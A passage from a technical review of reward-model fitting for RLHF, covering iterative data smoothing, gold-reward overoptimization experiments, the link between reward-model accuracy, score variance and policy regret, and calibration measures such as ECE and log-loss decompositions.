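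Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. The data-weighted error of the fit shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The policy based on the plain fit stayed bad, while the regret of the pessimistic policy approached zero.

### How iterative data smoothing works

Confidence bounds are hard to compute for neural networks, so *Iterative Data Smoothing* proposes a substitute that changes the labels instead of the rewards. It works as follows:

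1. Give each comparison its recorded label, 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Move each label a fraction s of the way towards the model's predicted probability, then return to step 2.

If annotators have compared a pair many times, the model matches their win rate before the labels move much. The model has learned little about a pair they have compared only once and predicts about ½, so the label moves towards ½ before the model can fit it. With s = 0.7, a label of 1 falls to 0.65 after one epoch and to about 0.55 after two.

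Zhu and colleagues state that the method's only resting point gives all responses the same score. They argue that, with suitable step sizes, the score gaps of well-covered pairs still get close to their true values during training. But the statement about the resting point does not apply to the algorithm as printed. The proof uses one shared label for all comparisons of a pair and moves the labels of conflicting outcomes towards opposite probabilities. In the algorithm, each label moves towards the model's prediction for its own comparison, so training comes to rest whenever the labels match the predictions, whatever the scores are.

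For a reward that is linear in fixed features, it is possible to work out where it comes to rest. Write x_i for the difference in features in comparison i and α for the model's step size. In each small step,

- θ changes by α × average of (y_i − σ(θ·x_i)) x_i;
- the label y_i changes by −s (y_i − σ(θ·x_i)).

The sum of θ and (α/s) × average of y_i x_i therefore never changes. If θ starts at 0 and the labels end up equal to the predictions, the final θ satisfies

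(s/α) θ = average of (recorded label − σ(θ·x_i)) x_i.

The right-hand side is minus the gradient of the original log-loss, so this θ minimizes the log-loss plus (s/2α)‖θ‖², a standard penalty on large weights known as ridge regularization. In this simple setting, iterative data smoothing therefore gives the same result as ridge regularization with the original labels. The equivalence is exact only for small steps and fixed features, so it does not carry over directly to neural networks.

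In the first example, after C has won its only comparison, the method with s/α = 0.1 gives A, B and C scores of 0.40, −0.40 and 0.01, so A ranks first again. But shrinking the gap between A and B raises the excess log-loss to 0.0040 nats, more than twice that of the model that ranks C first. A developer who chose between the two models by expected log-loss would choose the one that ranks C first and loses all the reward.

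Zhu and colleagues tried a second version, which keeps the labels fixed and gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome the model is unsure about. They prove that the true reward is a stationary point of this version, but in preliminary experiments it still overfitted and performed worse than the first. They conclude that results for unlimited data may be a poor guide when there are few samples relative to parameters.

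The method in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gradually moves each label towards the value that would make the gradient on that pair zero, which keeps the model close to its starting preferences where coverage is poor. For the Bradley–Terry log-loss, that value is the model's own predicted probability, so the method updates labels in the same direction as iterative data smoothing, although the paper distinguishes the two.

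### Tests of the method

The bandit tests in *Iterative Data Smoothing* use 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, with the same kind of uneven coverage as the three-response problem. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the expected log-loss began to rise as training continued, and subtracting a confidence bound did not prevent this. With iterative data smoothing, the loss fell until it levelled off. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, only the policy based on the smoothed labels reached the best true reward.

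These tests illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often the method helps. Zhu and colleagues used one random seed and note that the results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled. They also averaged the log-loss over all pairs instead of over the comparison distribution, so errors on rare pairs counted much more than they would in an ordinary held-out test. Pessimism may have failed because its guarantee requires bounded scores and the scores here were unbounded.

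The neural-network tests use a public dataset of comparisons between more and less helpful or harmless responses. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward and generated new labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. The test loss started to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, whereas with iterative data smoothing it kept falling until it converged.

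For each method, they kept the reward model with the lowest validation loss and used it to train a 125-million-parameter policy with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The policy's gold reward started to decline within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the smoothed one. Early stopping alone does not explain the difference, because both reward models came from their lowest-loss checkpoints.

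A second dataset, of summaries, gave a result closer to the three-response example. With ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy did not drop much over further epochs, and the two methods produced reward models with similar loss and accuracy. The policies trained on those reward models still differed significantly in gold reward.

It is less clear that the relabelling itself was responsible. The tests used s = 0.7, so a recorded label kept 30% of its weight after one epoch and 9% after two, and the model then trained mostly on its own earlier predictions. Zhu and colleagues compared the method only with ordinary training. Comparing it with a ridge penalty or constant soft labels would show whether updating the labels adds anything. They also found that restoring the best checkpoint after every epoch helped, because poor labels in one epoch could harm the model. The experiments date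 from January 2024 and used models far smaller than those leading developers now train.

### What changes when responses share parameters

The constructions prove that maximum likelihood can itself produce a model with small average errors and large regret, however large the dataset. They don't show how often real preference data lead to such cases, which depends on how the reward model generalizes.

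In the three-response problem, every response has its own score. If a developer fitted a model like this to a real preference dataset, where most responses appear only once, the score gap between the two responses would be infinite in nearly every pair. A neural network scores all responses with the same parameters, so a wrong label on one response competes with the labels on similar responses.

The four-response problem is closer to this situation, and in it the sharing spreads the mistake, so one label on a2 also makes the reward for a1 too high, though annotators compared a1 n − 1 times. Something similar could happen in a real dataset with a trait that almost never differs between the two responses in a pair, such as the language of the answer or an unusual format. A few noisy labels could then set the reward for every response with that trait. Neither paper measures how common such traits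 are among the features that a trained reward model uses.

The error in both constructions comes from random noise in the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting and overoptimization. If annotators consistently favour confident answers over correct ones, for example, the labels are wrong on average even for pairs with thousands of comparisons. Neither pessimism nor smoothing would correct that, because both rely on the data where it is plentiful.

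## Training experiments with a known reward

To find out how often reward errors lead to bad language model policies, researchers train policies in experiments where a gold reward defines which responses are better. They can then measure regret directly. In experiments from 2024 and 2025, more accurate reward models usually produced better policies, but models of similar accuracy often produced policies of very different quality.

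### How the experiments work

The design has four steps:

1. Choose an existing reward model as the gold reward and let it pick the better response in each pair.
2. Fit new reward models to these labels by minimizing the log-loss.
3. Optimize a policy against each fitted model, by best-of-N sampling or by policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average score.
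4. Score the policy's responses with the gold reward.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit this design to Gao and colleagues, who wanted to study overoptimization without paying for human labels. The tests of iterative data smoothing also used it. The design lets researchers label any response with the gold reward, including those the policy produces late in training. They can also train a policy on the gold reward and measure how much worse a policy trained on the fitted model does.

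The design assumes that a single scoring function explains all preferences, so annotators never disagree about values and their preferences never form a cycle. Any noise in the labels is random, so the experiments leave out consistent annotator bias. The gold reward is also a neural network, often with similar pretraining to the models trained to imitate it. If both overrate flattery, for example, the experiment counts flattery as quality. Regret measured by people could therefore be larger than these experiments suggest. The policies described below have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading developers' models.

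### Accuracy and regret across ten reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The flips overlapped, so the training sets with 10% and 15% of labels flipped differed in only 5% of their labels.

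Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels leaves the majority preference unchanged, so with unlimited data and enough flexibility, all ten models would order responses identically. They differ because the training sample is limited and noisy.

For each combination, Wen and colleagues computed the share of the possible gain that the policy kept:

The normalized gold reward is the policy's gain in gold reward from the start, divided by the gain from the same start for a policy optimized on the gold reward.

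A value of 1 means no regret compared with optimizing the gold reward directly. They measured this share for best-of-1,280 sampling and for PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Accuracy here means order agreement, because the gold reward ranks the test pairs without noise. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more accurate model always gave the better policy.

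Choosing the most accurate of the nine models was better than choosing at random, but far from reliable. Wen and colleagues scored this choice 1 if the chosen model gave the best policy, ½ if it gave the second best, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-1,280 and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice.

### How the choice of test pairs matters

The first correlations used the response pairs of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Other ways of measuring the reward models changed the rank correlation with the share of the gain:

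| Measure | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Order agreement on RewardBench's own pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Order agreement on pairs from the model being optimized | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Order agreement on pairs from Vicuna-7B, a different model | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Order agreement over five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error over five responses per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

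Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. For best-of-1,280, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further towards high-reward responses.

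The correlation between accuracy and the result also depended on the prompts used to measure accuracy. With best-of-1,280, the result on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code prompts. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy and the result on maths prompts was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

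Of the measures in the table, expected calibration error is the closest to log-loss. It is the average difference between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. Its weak correlation is unsurprising in this setting, because the scale of the scores affects calibration but doesn't affect best-of-N sampling or the best policy without a KL penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence about training with a KL penalty, where the scale does affect the best policy.

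A moderate KL penalty made accuracy more informative. In a separate set of PPO runs, the correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a weight of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 with a weight of 0.1. This fits the theory of coverage, since a policy that stays near its starting point produces responses more like those in the test pairs. Accuracy was much less informative when the reward models differed in their training data than when they differed in size.

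### What normally distributed errors would imply

Wen and colleagues also work out what the relationship would be if the model's score were the gold reward plus independent noise, r = r* + z, with both parts normally distributed. Let σ_r and σ_z be their standard deviations. The correlation between the score and the gold reward is then

ρ = σ_r / √(σ_r² + σ_z²).

For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in gold reward have the same correlation ρ. Wen and colleagues calculate the order agreement numerically, but it has a simple formula:

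order agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

If both averages are 0, a response with score r has an expected gold reward of ρ²r, so best-of-N sampling obtains only part of the reward its scores predict. For any N, its gain in gold reward is ρ times the gain from selecting by the gold reward itself.

| Order agreement | Expected gold reward per unit of score | Share of the best-of-N gain kept |
|---|---|---|
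| 60% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

Under these assumptions, order agreement determines regret exactly, and selecting from more responses never lowers the gold reward. The measurements contradict both predictions. When the gold reward was the model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as N grew. When it was the model trained on 15% flipped labels, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly all the other models, even though some of the combinations had similar accuracy. Normally distributed noise cannot produce such a decline, so some responses with very high scores must have had larger errors than that assumption allows. These errors barely affect an average over ordinary pairs.

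### The accuracy paradox

Also in October 2024, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) found that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with the most accurate ones.

They used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, with 3,853 training questions. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of language models. Separate reward models judged whether an answer was relevant, factual and complete, and Chen and colleagues varied their accuracy by stopping training at different points:

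| Quality judged | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

They trained the policies with PPO and a KL penalty. For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. Their explanation is that very accurate reward models can cause the policy to overfit.

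The evidence for a paradox is weak, mainly because the experiment had no gold reward. The final judges were learned models that were wrong on 22% to 30% of their own test cases and hardly more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment. A policy could therefore score well by producing answers that the judges overrated. In addition, the reward models for relevance and factuality were classifiers, with fixed rewards of ±0.3 or ±0.5 for each prediction, so the result doesn't directly concern Bradley–Terry scores.

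Chance could also explain part of the pattern. The settings list a single random seed, and the main results are surface plots without error bars. When many reward models are compared, only one has the highest accuracy and many have moderate accuracy. If the results are noisy, the best policy will often come from a moderately accurate model even when accuracy helps on average.

One detail of the study anticipated later work. With the smallest policy, the reward model that gave the best result had more variable scores for relevance and completeness than the most accurate one, but less variable scores for factuality.

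### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (March 2025), Razin and colleagues explain how variability can matter, focusing on the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's responses. This variance equals half the mean squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from that policy.

The connection is easiest to see for a policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Raising the logit of response y changes the average score at a rate of

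π(y) × (r(y) − average score).

The squares of these rates add up to at most the variance of the scores, so the gradient's length is at most their standard deviation. If all the responses the policy is likely to produce have almost the same score, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes the policy.

Suppose a policy gives a good response almost half the time, a bad one almost half the time, and a terrible one once in a million. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Two reward models score them as follows.

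| | Good | Bad | Terrible | Order agreement, all pairs equally common | Training time until the good response has a 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 100% | 664 |
| Model Q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 6.6 |

The times are in arbitrary units and assume gradient ascent in very small steps without a KL penalty. The policy trains a hundred times faster with model Q, even though Q scores the terrible response above the bad one. That error does no harm here because the policy almost never produces the terrible response.

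Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues extends this to ordinary language models, which produce a response token by token. Let V be the average variance of the scores over the initial policy's responses to the training prompts. The time until the policy's average reward rises by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), whether reward means the true reward or the model's score. The proof shows that when the variance is small, the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The bound is looser than the example, since dividing V by a thousand raises the bound only tenfold.

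Theorem 2 covers policies with a separate logit for each response. For any such initial policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with a model that misorders nearly every pair can raise it quickly if that model scores one sufficiently good response far above all the others. Theorem 3 shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy, because a model may separate the responses that one policy produces but not those of another.

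Both theorems show only what is possible, so they do not imply that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others train it slowly. Their work therefore supports Chen and colleagues' weaker claim, that the most accurate reward model need not give the best policy, but it does not support the idea that moderate accuracy is best.

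### The experiments on score variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the gold reward. They fitted five reward models, replacing between 0% and 100% of the dataset's response pairs with pairs sampled from the initial policy. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps in the gold reward without changing the order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training.

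| Reward function | Score variance | Order agreement on the policy's responses | Order agreement on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

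Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For about the first two epochs, training on a fitted reward model could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward, while order agreement on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But these correlations are based on at most seven reward functions. Among the five fitted models, variance and order agreement on the policy's responses always rise together, as the table shows. They diverge only in the artificial cases. The experiment therefore confirms that low variance can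 slow training, but it does not show that variance is a better guide than on-policy accuracy for reward models fitted in the usual way.

Accuracy on the dataset's responses was misleading, because the model trained only on those responses was the most accurate on them and the least accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that such models gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimization. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that the source of the test responses mattered little. A likely reason is that Razin and colleagues changed the training responses, while Wen and colleagues trained all ten models on the same responses and varied only the labels. If one of those ten models did well on one set of responses, it probably did well on others.

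In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four published reward models. The reward model that gave the highest gold reward depended on the policy, as Theorem 3 allows. The least accurate of the four had the highest score variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most but did not give the highest gold reward.

### Separating slow training from wrong scores

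Low variance and wrong scores can both leave a policy with a low true reward after a fixed amount of training, but they need different remedies. If the order is right and the scores vary too little, the true reward keeps rising with further training. If the reward model overrates some responses, further training can make the policy worse by making it produce those responses more often. The two cases also differ under best-of-N sampling, which doesn't use gradients. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

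With a KL penalty, compressed scores change the optimal policy as well as the speed of training. In the example above, suppose the penalty has β = 0.1. The optimal policy under Model P then gives the good response a probability of only 52.5%, however long training lasts, because a score difference of 0.01 is small relative to β. Under Model Q, the probability exceeds 99.9%.

Log-loss can detect this problem when accuracy cannot. On pairs of the good and the bad response, Model P has an excess log-loss of 0.109 nats, while Model Q has none. More generally, if e is the root-mean-square gap error over independent pairs from the policy, the standard deviation of the model's scores is at least the true standard deviation minus e/√2. A reward model with small gap errors on the policy's own responses therefore can't be much flatter than the true reward. But if the true reward itself varies little,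 as the gold reward did in the Pythia experiment, even a model that reproduced it exactly would train the policy slowly.

### Equal accuracy before a shift in wording

Training a policy changes the responses that the reward model has to score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues show that two reward models with the same accuracy on responses similar to their training data can have very different accuracy on new ones. They did not train policies with these reward models, so the experiments measure accuracy and not regret.

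The experiments compared two ways of getting a score from a language model. An explicit reward model replaces the last layer with one that outputs a number, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. An implicit reward model computes its score from the language model's own probabilities, as β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Both can start from the same language model and minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same data. The table gives average accuracies over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

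| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Held-out examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths responses with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| General chat | Held-out examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

After training on maths, the explicit and implicit reward models were indistinguishable on held-out examples, but the implicit models' accuracy was close to chance once the wording changed. After training on general chat, however, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on maths and code.

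A simplified case explains the sensitivity to wording. Suppose every response is a single token, and training changes only the last layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. In an implicit reward model, the reward gap between two tokens depends only on their two rows, so training on a preference for "yes" over "no" changes only those rows. Two tokens that never occur in training, such as "sure" and "never", keep their initial gap of 0, and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit model uses one set of weights for all responses, so if the network represents "sure" much as it represents "yes", training raises the scores of both. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting both types can reach zero training loss, but only the explicit model can generalize to new tokens.

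The difference was even larger in a controlled experiment where the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, in a few fixed phrasings. Both types of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, so training had made the implicit models usually prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

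Implicit models can learn to recognize good responses without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but never produced one. This result counts against some researchers' earlier proposal that implicit models do worse because they have to learn both tasks.

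The coverage guarantees for general reward classes do not determine how much larger a neural network's errors can be on the policy's responses than on the compared pairs. In these experiments, that ratio evidently depends on how the network computes the reward, which held-out accuracy on familiar responses does not show.

### Reweighting the comparisons as the policy moves

One way to handle such shifts is to refit the reward model for the responses that the policy now produces. A method published by Ackermann and colleagues in July 2025 does this without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the policy has become more likely to produce.

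If the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, the fit with the lowest log-loss on responses from the initial policy π_1 generally differs from the best fit for the current policy π_i. More data from π_1 doesn't remove this difference, so even unlimited comparisons may lead to the wrong policy. If the model could represent the true reward, both fits would agree wherever the data covered the responses, and reweighting the comparisons toward π_i would mainly add noise.

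To estimate the log-loss under π_i, they multiply the loss on each comparison by

w = [π_i(y_w | x) × π_i(y_l | x)] / [π_1(y_w | x) × π_1(y_l | x)].

The prompt's probability and the annotator's choice probability cancel, so computing w requires only the two policies. Theorem 1 limits the result of minimizing the weighted loss. If no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected log-loss under π_i exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

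4W × (complexity of the class) + WC √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

The complexity term measures how well the class can fit random labels on n comparisons, and it shrinks as n grows. The number of comparisons needed to make the second term small grows as W². For gaps up to 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing that term alone to 0.005 nats takes about 510,000 comparisons when W = 1 and 51 million when W = 10. Weights for language models can be far larger. If each response in a pair has 100 tokens and the policy makes every token 10% more likely, the weight is about 190 million.

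With language models, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples. They also shrink the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 190 million into 1.02. After each retraining, they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one.

The method produced better policies than standard training in every comparison. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of summaries that scored higher than the reference summary under the gold reward rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. In five other settings, each with one seed, the gain ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward as both annotator and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

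It is much less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-seed comparison on the summarization task, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain from 59.6% to 68.6% came from letting the policy move further in stages, although weakening the penalty in standard PPO did not achieve the same result. Varying the exponent applied to the weights between 0.001 and 0.03 also had no consistent effect. The language-model experiments therefore support retraining in stages, but they do not test the fully weighted loss that the theorem covers. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional responses and a very small reward model. The policy in that problem came close to the best possible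 policy after three rounds, while standard PPO stagnated.

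## Measurements of calibration and error size in trained reward models

When preference labels come from people, developers can check whether a reward model's predicted preference probabilities match the choices people make, but they cannot compare its reward gaps with the true ones. A model can pass this calibration check and still have large errors in its reward gaps, and it can fail the check even if it orders every pair correctly.

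### Calibration and how to measure it

When a reward model's scores for two responses differ by Δ, its confidence on that pair is σ(|Δ|), the probability it assigns to the higher-scoring response being preferred. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its label accuracy at every confidence level. For example, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response in 80% of the pairs where the model's confidence is 80%.

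Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. Researchers sort the test pairs into bins by confidence and take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here is an example with 1,000 pairs:

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Label accuracy | Difference |
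|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| 90–100% | 200 | 96% | 82% | 14 points |

The ECE is 8.2 points. This model is overconfident, since its average confidence is 75.2% and its accuracy is 67%.

Some of a measured ECE is sampling noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would have an ECE of about 2 points on 1,000 pairs, because the accuracy within each bin varies by chance. A model can also have a low ECE when its confidences are uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the average has an ECE of zero, because all its predictions fall into one bin. A reward model with 67% accuracy would have an ECE of zero if its confidence were 67% on every pair, but its confidence would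 not help identify which pairs it is likely to get wrong.

### How log-loss divides into two parts

Log-loss penalizes this lack of information as well as poor calibration. Let p be the model's probability that annotators prefer y1, and let p* be the true probability. Let c be the average of p* over all pairs that receive the same p. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) derives a general identity that, for reward models, becomes

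excess log-loss = E_μ[KL(c‖p)] + E_μ[KL(p*‖c)],

where KL(a‖b) is the KL divergence between yes-or-no distributions with probabilities a and b. The first term is the calibration part. The second is the separation part, which is positive when the model gives the same probability to pairs on which annotators divide differently.

Suppose that in half of all pairs, 95% of annotators prefer the better response, and in the other half, 55% do. The table compares three reward models on these pairs.

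| Model | Calibration part | Separation part | ECE | Label accuracy | Order agreement | Root-mean-square gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, 75% confidence on every pair | 0 | 0.119 nats | 0 | 75% | 100% | 1.45 |
| True gaps doubled | 0.052 nats | 0 | 4.8 points | 75% | 100% | 2.09 |
| Wrong order on the 55% pairs, 70% confidence on every pair | 0 | 0.168 nats | 0 | 70% | 50% | 1.66 |

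The first two models have the best possible accuracy, even though one is miscalibrated and the other has poor separation. The third model's mistakes lower its accuracy by only 5 points, because annotators are almost evenly divided on those pairs. The model that misorders half of the pairs has an ECE of zero.

The model with doubled gaps has the lowest log-loss of the three but the largest gap error. Most of that error comes from the pairs on which 95% of annotators agree, where the logistic function is flatter.

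A developer can estimate the calibration part from ordinary preference data, but not the separation part. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes the calibration part as how much the best possible adjustment of the predictions would lower the loss. The developer can therefore estimate it by fitting an adjustment on some held-out pairs and measuring how much the log-loss falls on others. The remaining loss combines the separation part with the unknown floor set by annotator disagreement.

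### How large the ranking errors are

Researchers have also measured the size of the score gap when a reward model prefers the wrong response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) compared two reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators rate how much better one response is on a seven-level scale. One was trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't use the strength of the preference. The other was trained on the full ratings. It models the probability that y1 is better by at least level k as σ(Δ − ζ_k), and training fits the thresholds ζ_k together with the scores.

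| Result on RewardBench | Bradley–Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 433 | 282 |
| Mean gap on those pairs | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest gap on those pairs | about 20 | about 2.5 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude from raw score differences that the ordinal model's errors are 87% less severe and occur on ambiguous pairs, but the two models' scores may not be on the same scale. Dividing every Bradley–Terry score by 7.6 would reduce the mean gap on misordered pairs to 0.50 and the largest to about 2.6, almost exactly the ordinal model's figures, but all 433 errors would remain.

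Another reason to expect the ordinal and Bradley–Terry scores to differ in scale is that the ordinal training penalizes large thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues show that this penalty also limits the scores, which kept growing throughout training without it. They describe no similar limit for the Bradley–Terry model, whose scores can grow in the same way once it fits the training pairs.

The difference in size may still indicate poor calibration. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3.827 means 97.9% confidence in the wrong response, while a gap of 0.501 means 62.3%. If the Bradley–Terry model is often that confident when it is wrong, it may be overconfident in general, and scaling down its rewards would improve its calibration. To test for a difference beyond scale, researchers could fit a multiplier for each model's rewards on the same held-out pairs and compare the resulting log-losses.

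The 35% fall in the number of errors does not depend on scale, but it comes from one base model and one random seed, and the comparison is with a model that received less information. A Bradley–Terry loss with fixed margins also uses the strength ratings. A model trained with this loss, on the same base model and dataset, had an average RewardBench accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinal model, but it did slightly better on RM-Bench (65.7% versus 65.1%).

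### Calibration on benchmarks

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of published Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the "Ties" category, which allows several correct responses. Each remaining prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They did not fit any adjustment, so each model kept the scale from its training.

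The Plackett–Luce model is the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to four responses. In this model, the probability that a response with score r is the best is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Thies and colleagues compared these probabilities with how often the response was correct, using ten bins and pooling all four positions.

The formula printed for this experiment divides the raw scores by their sum, without exponentials. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%, while the Plackett–Luce model gives 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would also change the printed formula's results, but not the Plackett–Luce probabilities. The formula may be a misprint, since the paper exponentiates a network's outputs elsewhere. The results measure calibration only if the actual calculation used exponentials.

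Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall benchmark score and, among the categories, for safety and staying on topic. It was weakest for maths and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is less informative on these tasks because a small error can make a whole response wrong.

Part of the correlation could arise automatically. Suppose two models each give their top response a probability of 91% and the other three 3% each. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their pooled ECEs are 5.5 and 15.5 points. The more accurate model has the lower ECE only because both assign the same probabilities. Rescaling each model's scores before comparing them would remove much of this effect.

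The benchmark's labels also differ from those that Bradley–Terry training fits. If 80% of annotators pick the correct answer on some kind of question, a model that is calibrated to annotators has a confidence of 80%. If the benchmark always marks that answer as correct, the same model is underconfident by 20 percentage points. A reward model's calibration therefore depends on which pairs it is tested on and how they are labelled.

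In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (February 2026) reported a much lower ECE for a reward model trained without preference pairs. They took 186,000 responses from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and used a separate language model to infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict this satisfaction on a four-level scale.

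Peng and colleagues converted the resulting scores into preference probabilities with Platt scaling, which sets confidence to σ(a × gap + b). They fitted a and b on half of the pairs in RM-Bench's "Normal" set and tested on the other half. WildReward had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM.

These figures describe the scores after they were adjusted to the same benchmark, so they don't show how well calibrated WildReward would be on other pairs. The constant b also makes a low ECE easy to obtain. WildReward's larger version is 78.4% accurate on this set, so setting a = 0 and b = 1.29 would give it 78.4% confidence on every pair and an ECE close to zero. A similar choice would also bring ArmoRM's ECE close to zero. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such adjustments, warns that calibration error alone can be misleading for this reason, and compares the adjustments by how much they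 lower a measure such as log-loss.

A second result is better evidence that WildReward's gaps are informative. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of them, accuracy rose to 87%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs must have been roughly 70%. A model with the same confidence on every pair could not separate them this way.

### How calibration changes with the responses

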